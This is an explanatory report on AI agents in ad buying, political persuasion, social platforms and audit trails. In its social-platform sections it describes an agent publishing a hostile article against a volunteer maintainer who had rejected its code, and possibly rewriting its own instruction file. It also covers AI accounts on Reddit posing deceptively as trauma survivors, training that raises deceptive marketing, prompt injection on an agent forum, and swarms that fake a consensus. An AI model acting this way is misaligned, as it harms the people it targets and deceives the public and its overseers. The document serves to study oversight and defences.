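Suppose a shop advertising on Meta will pay $20 for a sale, and the system estimates that a viewer has a 1 in 500 chance of buying. Showing that viewer the ad is then worth 4 cents to the shop. For a rival that will pay only $15 but has a 1 in 250 chance of a sale, it is worth 6 cents, so the rival will usually win, though Meta also adjusts for ad quality. A separate auction runs for each ad space and takes milliseconds, so nobody could approve each bid.

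The models that choose audiences and set bids mostly predict behaviour, and similar systems predate language-model agents. Language models now write much of the ad text and increasingly operate the controls that marketing staff used to.

Advertisers can set fewer hard limits than they may expect. If the shop's owner enters an age range or an interest, Advantage+ treats it as a suggestion. Only the location and minimum age are firm limits. Excluding a placement such as Messenger from a single campaign takes that whole campaign out of Advantage+, but excluding it for the entire account doesn't.

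### What runs without approval in late 2026

Outside agents can also run campaigns on Meta. A connected agent can create, edit and delete campaigns and build lists of people to target, according to *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026). Account owners can restrict an agent to reading data or make it ask for approval. Google's own MCP server, released in April 2026, could only read data at launch, according to the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026). But an agent can still make changes through Google's ordinary API, and Google's Performance Max campaigns already choose bids, audiences and placements automatically.

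Meta reviews advertisements for breaches of its policies. Its *Best Practices* for developers says that new text, images or targeting trigger a review, but changes to the bid, budget or schedule do not. An agent could therefore multiply a budget by ten without triggering a review. An advertisement that enters review while paused stays paused afterwards, so as a simple safeguard the advertiser can let the agent create campaigns only in a paused state and have a person start them. Digital Applied recommends doing this for about a month before an agent touches live budgets, and requiring approval for each budget change after that.

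Meta's own assistant is gaining similar powers. MediaPost's *Meta Rolls Out AI Business Assistant To All Advertisers, Agencies* reports that the assistant can update spending limits. In October 2026, Meta expanded its ability to act and let it remember what an advertiser had tried in earlier months (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Advertising Week*).

These tools are part of a larger plan to automate advertising. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Aims To Fully Automate Advertising With AI By 2026* relays a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Meta wanted AI to be able to create and target entire advertisements by the end of 2026. Most of the tools this requires now exist. Meio & Mensagem's *Meta lança ferramentas e agentes de IA para anunciantes* (2026) reports that advertisers can create a campaign by conversation, describe an audience in ordinary language and turn a still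 image into a video.

Advertisers have been slower to give up control. Marketers interviewed for Marketing Brew's *How Meta's AI push is changing ad creation* (2026) thought full automation was much further off, and one agency said most of its clients worried about the legal risks of AI-generated images. Some complained that Meta switches on new AI features by default, so they have to hunt for what has changed. Meta replied that since March 2026 it has saved the preference of anyone who opts out of its AI changes to text and images. Exame's *Brand Memory* (2026) reports that Meta is also testing a built-in step for approving new advertisements, which suggests it expects many customers to keep checking them.

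### When the money goes to the wrong place

If an agent misreads a daily budget of $500 as $5,000 on a Friday evening, the owner could lose an extra $11,250 by Monday morning. The error will be obvious in the account, but Meta delivered the ads the agent ordered and has little reason to refund them. A card limit is a safer cap than a limit in the advertising account, which the agent might be able to raise.

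Advertisers have a better claim when the platform is at fault. On 23 April 2023, a malfunction caused Meta's system to spend many advertisers' daily budgets within hours, and Meta later refunded some of them. The failures were correlated because all these businesses relied on the same automated buyer.

Other losses come from invalid traffic, meaning views and clicks from bots or from people with no interest in the product. A company might click on a rival's ads to use up the rival's budget, and a website owner might use bots to earn more from the ads on their site. Platforms filter out much of this traffic and generally don't charge advertisers for the invalid clicks they detect.

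Undetected fakes can cost an advertiser more than the wasted clicks, because the system learns from them. Suppose a company that installs solar panels spends $1,000 a day on advertising and pays $40 for each genuine enquiry, which brings in 25. Bots then start submitting fake enquiries, which cost the company $8 each. The system moves 80% of the budget to the source that looks cheaper, and the company now gets 100 fake enquiries and five real ones. Its reported cost per enquiry has fallen from $40 to under $10, so the campaign looks successful until the sales staff phone the enquirers. Reporting completed sales to the system, instead of enquiries, would remove most of the bots' influence.

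Scammers can also use these tools to produce many versions of a fraudulent advertisement and find one that passes review. The automated campaign then works as its owner intended, and the people who see it bear the loss. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad.

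### Does competing for approval make models deceptive?

A campaign that moves money towards whatever sells will favour a false claim if it sells better. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when language models are trained on this kind of success. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, campaign for election candidates and write social media posts about news stories.

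For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote competing messages. Twenty simulated people, each played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with a different life story, commented on two messages and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

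Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then checked messages on 1,024 new items in each task. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populist language in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
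| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but some of the increases are small. The paper's summary reports a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which is Llama's change from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. The summary pairs this with a 6.3% increase in sales, but that figure comes from the other training method. It means that the trained model won about 56.3% of its contests against the untrained version instead of half, not that revenue rose by 6.3%. Qwen's disinformation on social media is a stronger result, nearly tripling from about 17 posts to 49. In one example, a trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

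El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described only by traits such as age, income and education. Misrepresentation and populist language increased again, by 18.0% and 19.3% on average. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The harmful effect therefore depends partly on which audience the model is optimised for.

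The researchers also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more appealing. It doesn't show that real customers would reward deception in the long run, because unlike the simulated audience, they receive the product, and if it's the wrong one they can return it and leave a bad review.

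An advertising system can produce a similar effect without retraining a model. Suppose an agent writes ten advertisements for a mattress, and one falsely claims that doctors recommend it. If that version sells 50% more mattresses for each dollar spent, the system will give it most of the budget, even though nobody asked for a false claim. A person who read all ten beforehand could remove it, but reading every advertisement is hard when a campaign has hundreds. One agency told Marketing Brew that a client's request for 300 pieces of advertising grew to 1,000 after the agency planned for different audiences.

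### How much can a chatbot change people's minds?

The largest experiments on real people concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in Britain to talk with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

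Across versions of the experiment, a conversation moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and 36% to 42% of the effect of those conversations remained a month later.

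Tailoring the argument to the individual, often the most feared technique, added less than half a point on average. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence worked much better, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be persuasive. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most convincing. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without the help or safeguards of a leading AI company.

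The more persuasive versions were also less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but didn't become significantly more convincing. Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of making many claims quickly, so a campaign that checked its chatbot's facts might keep most of the persuasive effect. El and Zou's simulations also link success with falsehood, but neither study shows that a model has to make false claims to succeed.

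In a later study, published in Nature in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for election candidates. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Opinions about well-known candidates may be harder to change than opinions about single policies, at least in a country as divided as the United States.

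### Attention in the laboratory and in ordinary life

All these participants had agreed to be in a study. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may not choose to have long political discussions with an AI system outside a survey. Getting people to start such a discussion is a bigger obstacle than keeping them in it. Participants in the Hackenburg study could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, so the conversations must have held some interest.

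The number of people reached can matter more than the effect on each. Suppose a campaign contacts a million people. If 5,000 of them have a full conversation that moves them 10 points, the average opinion across the million shifts by 0.05 points. If 50,000 instead read a short message that moves them 7 points, the average shifts by 0.35 points, seven times as much. The effects are close to those in the experiment, but the numbers of people are invented.

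This objection is weaker for selling, because customers often start the conversation themselves. Meta (2026) reports that more than a million businesses a week use its Business Agent, which answers questions and helps sell products on Messenger and WhatsApp. Someone who asks an agent whether a car seat fits a newborn will pay attention to the answer and may act on it within minutes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer who had relied on its chatbot's false account of bereavement discounts when buying a ticket. That customer had a screenshot and a financial loss to claim, whereas someone left with a mistaken opinion usually has neither.

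### What advertisement libraries record

Public ad libraries let outsiders search for paid messages. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to keep each ad in a library until a year after it last ran. Each entry must list the advertiser, who paid, the main targeting criteria and how many people saw the ad. In most other countries, Meta's library shows ordinary commercial ads only while they are running, though it keeps political ads for seven years.

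A journalist can use an ad library to find a false claim and see who paid for it, but usually only after people have seen it. The entry doesn't show whether a person approved the wording or whether anyone believed it. Ad libraries also leave out unpaid posts, including those from networks of fake accounts, and private conversations with sales agents. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its ad library was slow to search and omitted details such as who had paid.

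Advertisers have a fuller record of their own campaigns. Meta's *Ads MCP Server* documentation says a connected agent can read the account's change log, so an owner could use a separate, read-only agent to look for unexpected changes. Neither log would show that a successful advertisement was misleading.

### How serious are the failures?

The speed of the auction matters less than the time between writing an advertisement and showing it. Meta usually completes its own review within a day. If a person needs two minutes to check one advertisement, a day is 720 times as long as the check takes. Checking 1,000 versions would take 33 hours, so a day would be only about 0.7 times as long as needed, and some versions would go out unread.

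An owner can stop a campaign in seconds and may recover money lost to fake clicks or platform errors. False messages are much harder to reverse, since a correction won't reach everyone who saw the original. Xu and colleagues give an external message an irreversibility weight of 0.80, which seems reasonable for one email but may be too low for a false health claim that a million people have seen.

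Competitors and bots can distort the results an automated campaign learns from, and strangers can try to manipulate a sales agent directly. Advertisers also depend on the platform, which isn't an adversary in the same sense but sells the ad space, spends the budget and often measures the results. They can rely less on its figures by running a lift test, which compares sales among people who saw the campaign with sales among similar people who didn't.

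A spending cap limits what one advertiser can lose, but losses across a whole platform can still be large. Digiday's *Meta courts agencies with expanded ad tools while AI reshapes the industry* cites a forecast that Meta will earn $243 billion from digital advertising in 2026 and Google $240 billion. By late 2025, advertisers were spending at an annual rate of more than $60 billion through Meta's AI-powered tools, according to LongPort's *Meta Platforms (META) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. If those tools misdirected 1% of that spending, the total would be more than $600 million a year, mostly in amounts too small for any single advertiser to notice.

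Harm to the public has no comparable cap. A misleading advertisement can sell an ineffective medicine while all of the advertiser's metrics improve. The most practical protection is probably to have a person approve a list of factual claims and let the system vary only the pictures, tone and layout. Checking 20 claims takes less than an hour, and the work doesn't increase if the agent turns them into a thousand advertisements, as long as a hard limit blocks any advertisement with an unapproved claim.

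## What happens when agents act on social platforms?

An ordinary post is free and normally appears at once, without the review that platforms usually give paid advertisements before showing them. An agent with its own account can therefore publish without a budget or an entry in any ad library. Some of these agents post for their owners, some pose as voters on behalf of a campaign, and others have no clear purpose. In December 2025, agents in a project called AI Village sent well-known programmers unrequested "acts of kindness", which the programmer Willison (2026) describes as time-wasting spam.

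### OpenClaw

Many of the agents that appeared online in early 2026 ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers. *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes it as a set of prompts, a connector to services such as email and Slack, and a timer. The prompts are ordinary text files, including one called SOUL.md that describes the agent's personality. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* says OpenClaw made agents usable by people who can't program, because they can run one by sending it WhatsApp messages.

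An OpenClaw agent wakes on a timer, known as its heartbeat, as well as when its owner asks. The timer makes the biggest difference to supervision because the agent can act while its owner is asleep. By contrast, the agent that rebooked a dentist's appointment started work when its user asked it to.

The software was called Clawdbot until Anthropic objected to the name in January 2026, and then briefly Moltbot, as openskynet's *OpenClaw Lore* recounts. The website that made it famous takes its name from Moltbot.

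### Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum modelled on Reddit, where agents post, comment and vote while people watch. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion based on crustaceans and declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it the start of the singularity.

Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* found about 17,000 owners behind them, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone with a simple script could register as many agents as they liked, and Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was a model or a person sending in posts.

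Wiz could count the owners because Moltbook had left its entire database open. The founder, Matt Schlicht, had AI write all the code, and the database lacked the rules that limit who can read it. Anyone who found a key in the site's public code could obtain 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations and the tokens that controlled every agent's account. Some conversations contained keys to the owners' OpenAI accounts. Outsiders could also rewrite posts, which was arguably worse than the leak because it allowed prompt injection against the thousands of agents that read them. Moltbook fixed the problems about three hours after Wiz reported the details.

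Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought Moltbook, and the founders joined its AI research group, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*. By then Moltbook claimed 2.8 million agents and about 2 million posts. Agents seem to have kept posting after the sale, because *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026), revised in October, counts more than 4 million posts, though from only about 185,000 active agents. Their activity resembled that of human communities in several ways, with attention concentrated on a few posts and fading over time. People directing agents could produce the same patterns, so the resemblance doesn't show that the agents were acting on their own.

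### How much of it was autonomous?

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use timing to distinguish posts that agents made on their own from posts that people prompted. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while people will prompt it at irregular times. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours scores close to 0, while one that posts three times in ten minutes and then not again for two days scores well above 1.

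Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1). The rest scored in between.

These percentages are rough. An agent may check the site every four hours but sometimes decide not to post, which makes its timing irregular without any human involvement, and a person can order an agent to promote a cryptocurrency on a regular schedule. Li found no link between an agent's timing and how promotional its posts were. The main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents back in. Li reports that the irregular agents returned first, as expected if people were running them, but contradicts this when explaining a later rise in regular posting, saying that scheduled agents needed no manual work and came back before their owners did.

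The evidence of manipulation is stronger. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, nearly a third of those Li had collected at that point, almost all of them on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li also traced six viral themes and found that none clearly began with an autonomous agent, though Li could not classify the timing of two of the first authors.

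The agents behaved less dramatically on their own. When one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20 to 30% in human social networks.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make the library slightly faster. Shambaugh declined the change because matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new contributions and had reserved this task for beginners to learn from.

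The agent replied with a link to its blog, where it had published an article of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the agent had researched him and made obvious factual errors. A second post on the blog, crabby-rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), listed next steps, including an appeal to matplotlib's other maintainers. The agent later published an apology but left the first article online.

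The owner came forward anonymously several days later and described the agent as a social experiment. Its instructions were to find bugs in scientific software, submit fixes and blog about its work. The owner mostly sent it messages of five to ten words, and when the agent reported a comment, the owner usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but has not explained why the agent kept running for six more days.

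The agent's personality file, SOUL.md, described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down. Another instruction was not to be an "asshole", but no hard limit enforced it. The owner could not say when some lines had appeared. OpenClaw lets an agent edit the file, so the agent may have written them itself.

Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the owner ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person posing as an agent wrote or manually prompted it. The evidence for autonomy is that the agent was active for 59 hours without a break and produced long, researched posts faster than a person could. But nobody outside has seen its private logs, and the owner could have sent it instructions at any time. Willison finds autonomous action plausible but notes how easy it is to prompt an agent into such behaviour.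 Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* is more sceptical.

If the owner's account is true, the agent pursued a legitimate goal, getting its code accepted, by means nobody had asked for. The owner had run the agent on a sealed-off virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the owner's personal data but didn't limit what the agent could publish about other people.

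### Why deleting a post is not enough

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its article. Taking down the article would not have changed those readers' minds or removed their comments.

The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that it later admitted AI had fabricated. It withdrew the article, but an archived copy remains. An employer who searches for Shambaugh's name in five years, or has an agent do it, could find any version of the story without the correction.

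Deletion also destroys evidence. Shambaugh asked GitHub, the site where the dispute took place, to keep the agent's account online as a public record.

### The experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Someone who is persuaded awards the commenter a "delta". Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the process:

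1. A model selected new posts that it could answer without recent news.
2. For some posts, another model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics.
3. The system wrote 16 possible replies, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament.
4. An account published the winner, typically after about 15 minutes so that it didn't look automatic.

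A researcher checked every comment for harmful content, so these actions were supervised. The checks still let through comments in which the AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the moderators' notice reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* adds that the prompt for profiling users falsely stated that the users had consented.

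| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% |
| Based on the post alone | 17% |
| Trained on the forum's successful comments | 9% |
| Human comments, for comparison | 3% |

The gap between AI and people is large, but there are reasons for caution. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analyzed only 478, because the rest were later deleted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%, though that total includes comments the draft's analysis left out. Invented life stories may have made the AI more convincing than an honest version would have been. A delta is a public courtesy as well as a sign of a changed mind, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

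No users in the threads raised concerns that AI had written the comments. When the moderators revealed the experiment, Cornell's Sara Gilbert asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish, but these steps could not restore users' confidence that the forum's other members were human.

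### Could swarms of accounts sway an election?

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026) that the greater danger comes from many accounts working together. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities, coordinate towards a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

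Their central argument is that a swarm of AI accounts can create a false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, assuming those people made up their own minds. Suppose 60 residents comment on a proposed bus lane and 40 support it. One opponent then adds comments from 100 AI accounts, each with its own history and style. Three-quarters of the comments are now against the lane, although two-thirds of the residents who commented support it. A swarm could also test thousands of messages, harass a journalist from apparently unrelated accounts, or fill the web with text that later AI models learn from.

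Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and the evidence so far gives some reason to doubt them. They cite research on Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the material and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. *Don't Panic Yet* counters that the large effects predicted for generative AI in the 2024 elections did not happen, and that reaching the right voters remains difficult. Making text easier to produce does not solve that problem, and the experiments on persuasive chatbots did not face it because they recruited their participants.

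There is better evidence that such accounts exist and can attract attention. *Digital Yard Signs* identified at least 686 AI-run accounts that produced over 130,000 posts in a campaign to influence the 2024 US election, and found no sign that any had been suspended. A study reported in the University of Florida's *Social bots used in political campaigns can amplify messages and influence sentiment* (2026) found that older bots influenced which issues gained attention in Ohio's 2022 midterm election. Neither finding shows that the bots or AI-run accounts changed votes.

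*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from botnets and from AI personas that people still largely direct, so many networks would not count as swarms. The most capable networks may also be the hardest to find. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a company analysis by Two Six Technologies, reports that Russian and Chinese accounts are behaving more like people to avoid detection.

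A large effect on a national election therefore remains unproven. A small forum or a local consultation is easier to overwhelm, because a hundred accounts can outnumber all the other participants.

### Platform rules and hidden owners

The large platforms generally allow automation but ban deception. GitHub's terms permit a "machine account" if a person sets it up and takes responsibility for its actions. X's developer policy requires a bot account to disclose what it is and who is responsible for it. Meta prohibits networks of fake accounts that mislead people about who is behind them. Reddit's rules in 2025 banned misleading impersonation, and r/ChangeMyView also banned undisclosed AI.

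These rules depend heavily on owners being honest. MJ Rathbun identified itself as an agent, but nobody could tell who was responsible for it. A platform can see when accounts post, where they connect from and which ones act together, but normally not the prompt, the personality file or the owner's messages. The company that supplies the model may see the prompts, but Rathbun's owner switched between several companies' models, so none of them could have seen all the prompts.

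The Zurich accounts show the limits of pattern-based enforcement. Reddit removed some of them during the experiment for breaking its terms, but said it learned of the experiment only afterwards. Thirteen accounts were still active when the moderators published their notice.

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor continuously for unusual coordination, allow public audits and show users which posts probably come from a swarm. They acknowledge that genuine protest movements also post in sudden bursts, and that attackers can learn to imitate them. Labelling suspicious posts is therefore safer than removing them automatically, which could silence real people.

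### How exposed are the people who read the posts?

A post can reach readers within seconds, but it rarely has to. Unlike a share order, a blog article can wait an hour for approval with almost no harm. Li's autonomous agents each made about 11 posts a day. At two minutes per post, an owner could check one agent's posts in about 22 minutes a day, but checking 88 equally active agents would take more than 32 hours a day, an impossible task for one person.

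Reversibility is poor once people have read or copied a post, as it was for Shambaugh and the Reddit forum.

Agents on social platforms are highly exposed to adversaries because they constantly read text from strangers. Li cites research that found prompt injections in 2.6% of Moltbook's content. At that rate, an agent that reads 100 randomly chosen items has about a 93% chance of reading at least one injection, although most may fail.

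Most failures cost the agent's owner little. The harm falls on the person the agent attacks or the community it deceives, and a spending cap doesn't prevent it because publishing is free. The financial loss is usually small, but a single post can reach a very large audience.

Monitoring shows what an agent published more reliably than why. Readers spotted the attack on Shambaugh immediately because it was openly hostile, while the Zurich accounts went unrecognised for months because they were polite and plausible. An owner could prevent attacks like the one on Shambaugh with a publishing tool that holds any post naming a private person until someone approves it. Platforms need to act against deceptive accounts like the Zurich ones, since the owner wants the deception to work.

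## In which settings can anyone check what an agent did?

After the attack on Scott Shambaugh, anyone could read what the agent had published, but outsiders could not see its instructions or identify its owner. A regulator can trace a stock-market order to a broker and follow it from one exchange to the next, but can't see why an agent placed it. Most of these kinds of records existed before AI agents and serve other purposes, such as billing customers or catching market manipulation.

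### What useful monitoring needs

Suppose a company discovers that its agent has paid a $9,000 invoice from a supplier that doesn't exist. Useful monitoring would have five features:

- The record links the payment to a particular agent and to a person who is responsible for it. If the agent used an employee's login, the payment will look like the employee's.
- The record is complete, and the agent can't alter it. The harness can send its log to storage that the agent has no credentials for. The agent that attacked Shambaugh, by contrast, could edit its own personality file.
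- The record includes the information the agent acted on. Here that means the email containing the invoice, the agent's instructions and the version of the model.
- A person or program reads the record before the money is out of reach.
- Whoever reads it can stop the agent, for instance by cancelling its credentials.

An audit trail is a log that shows who acted, what they did and what they had read. It can explain a loss, but preventing one also requires someone who reads the log quickly enough and has the power to intervene.

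A record of what the agent read is also better evidence of why it acted than its own explanation. An investigator who has the exact prompt can run the same model many times, with and without a suspicious email, and see whether the email changes the result. Wang and Saxena used this method to measure the effect of a fake headline on trading agents. The method works only while the same version of the model is available.

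### The settings compared

The table shows what is typical in each setting. A careful owner can often do better.

| Setting | Who acted? | Is the record complete? | What had the agent read? | Is the reader fast enough? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and cloud | Often only a shared credential | For commands, if the agent can't reach the logs | Known if the owner keeps transcripts | Alerts are; people often aren't | The owner |
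| Power and water | Clear in a staffed control room | Usually, for equipment | Sensor data, but not always the prompt | On large grids; often not at small utilities | Operators |
| Cyber attack | Hidden | The victim has only traces | Hidden from the victim | Often not | The victim or the model's supplier |
| Cyber defence | Clear | Yes, unless an intruder alters it | Usually the alert and its evidence | For isolated machines; not for closed alerts | The security team |
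| Financial markets | Clear to the broker | For orders | Not in the order record | Software is; people rarely are | The owner, broker or exchange |
| Payments and procurement | Clear for cards; a pseudonym on a blockchain | For payments; often not for negotiations | Rarely the rival offers | Banks check cards; no bank checks x402 | The buyer or bank, before settlement |
| Advertising | The advertiser is usually clear | For paid ads; private chats are closed | Known to the owner or platform | Often only after publication | The advertiser or platform |
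| Social platforms | Often hidden | For posts, until someone deletes them | Hidden from readers | For open hostility; not for deception | The owner or platform |

### Detailed orders without reasons

US regulators took almost five months to publish their full account of the 2010 Flash Crash. Combining records from different markets was slow and prone to error (SEC, *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails*, 2026). In 2012 the SEC therefore required the exchanges to plan a single record, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It records each order across all markets, from creation through routing and any changes, until the order is cancelled or executed (*Self-Regulatory Organizations; Miami International Securities Exchange, LLC*, Federal Register, 2026). In 2024 the CAT collected 154 trillion events.

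If an agent sells 300 shares because of a fake headline, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) can show when and where the order went and the price it got. The headline isn't part of the order, so an investigator would have to get it from the customer or the agent's supplier.

*Identification of the relevant parties*, an EU rule that Britain has kept, also requires trading venues to record which person or algorithm at the firm submitting an order was responsible for the investment decision. Firms keep a similar field in their own records, but under the FCA's *Content and format of order records* they leave it blank if no person or algorithm within the firm made the decision. The field would presumably be blank for an order from a private customer's own AI agent.

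Supervisors also need to connect bad behaviour to a particular trading strategy, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. Firms must approve, timestamp and record every material change to an algorithm. ESMA's examples include retraining a machine-learning component and replacing a data feed, so switching to a new language model would probably count too. A firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm remains fully responsible for it and should be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. The briefing isn't binding, but it interprets binding rules.

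### Shared credentials, pseudonyms and closed systems

Public blockchains show every transfer but not who or what controls an address, so Hodge could only roughly estimate the agents' share of x402 payments.

Cloud logs have a similar weakness inside a single company. If an engineer, a backup script and an agent all use one token, the log may show the same credential for all three. In the disputed Amazon outage, the agent had its engineer's permissions, which makes this confusion more likely. A company can avoid it by giving each agent its own short-lived credential for each task. This also makes the agent easier to stop, because cancelling its credential doesn't lock out the engineer.

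Websites often can't identify visiting agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that only 7 of 30 agents published stable identifiers that a website could check, and 6 explicitly presented themselves as ordinary browser traffic. Only ChatGPT Agent signed each request cryptographically, so that a website could verify where it came from.

Outsiders have the least access to private conversations with sales agents, which no ad library records, and to attackers' systems, especially when the attacker runs an open model on private hardware.

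### What developers disclose

Staufer and colleagues examined public documentation for 30 widely used general-purpose agents, including Claude Code, Microsoft Copilot Studio and Perplexity's Comet browser, as of the end of 2025. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, eight of them on safety. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Only Claude Code had information for all eight safety items.

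| What the public information showed | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed action traces with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only notices about usage limits | 12 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| No results from internal safety tests | 25 |
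| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |

The gaps were largest for business agents, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Business agents also often run with less supervision. An employee sets one up step by step, but once deployed, it may start work whenever an email arrives, without anyone involved. Two of the five browser agents gave users no way to take part while a task was running. Four products that could run autonomously had no documented way to stop them.

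An empty entry doesn't prove that a product lacks the feature, because Staufer and colleagues read documents and did not test the agents. They invited every developer to correct the entries, but only four sent substantive comments. Some products will have changed since, and the index leaves out specialised agents, such as those built only for coding. Even so, a customer who relies on public information often can't tell whether an agent will leave a usable record.

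### Who has time to read the record?

If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, reviewing them all takes nearly 17 hours. One reviewer working an eight-hour day can check 960, leaving 1,040 unchecked. The problem is worse in trading. In *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), the law firm Debevoise expects people to struggle to approve AI recommendations before the opportunity passes.

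One solution is to check a random sample. Checking 100 of the 2,000 actions takes 50 minutes. If 20 of the 2,000 are wrong each day, the sample will contain one error on average, and none on about 36% of days. After 20 days the reviewer will have checked 2,000 actions and found about 20 errors, which is enough for a reasonable estimate of the failure rate.

But each error has only a 5% chance of being in the sample, so sampling is much better for measuring failures than for preventing them. The reviewer could use the same 50 minutes better by checking every irreversible action before the agent takes it and sampling the rest. With 20 irreversible actions a day, there would be time to sample 80 others.

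An automatic monitor can read everything the agent does. Suppose it flags 18 of the 20 errors and 2% of the correct actions. The reviewer then has about 58 actions to check, which takes 29 minutes, and two errors get through. Actual results, such as those from Xu and colleagues' scoring method, are encouraging but come from narrow tests. Monitors are less useful when they share the agent's blind spots, as the AI chief executive did in Anthropic's shop experiment.

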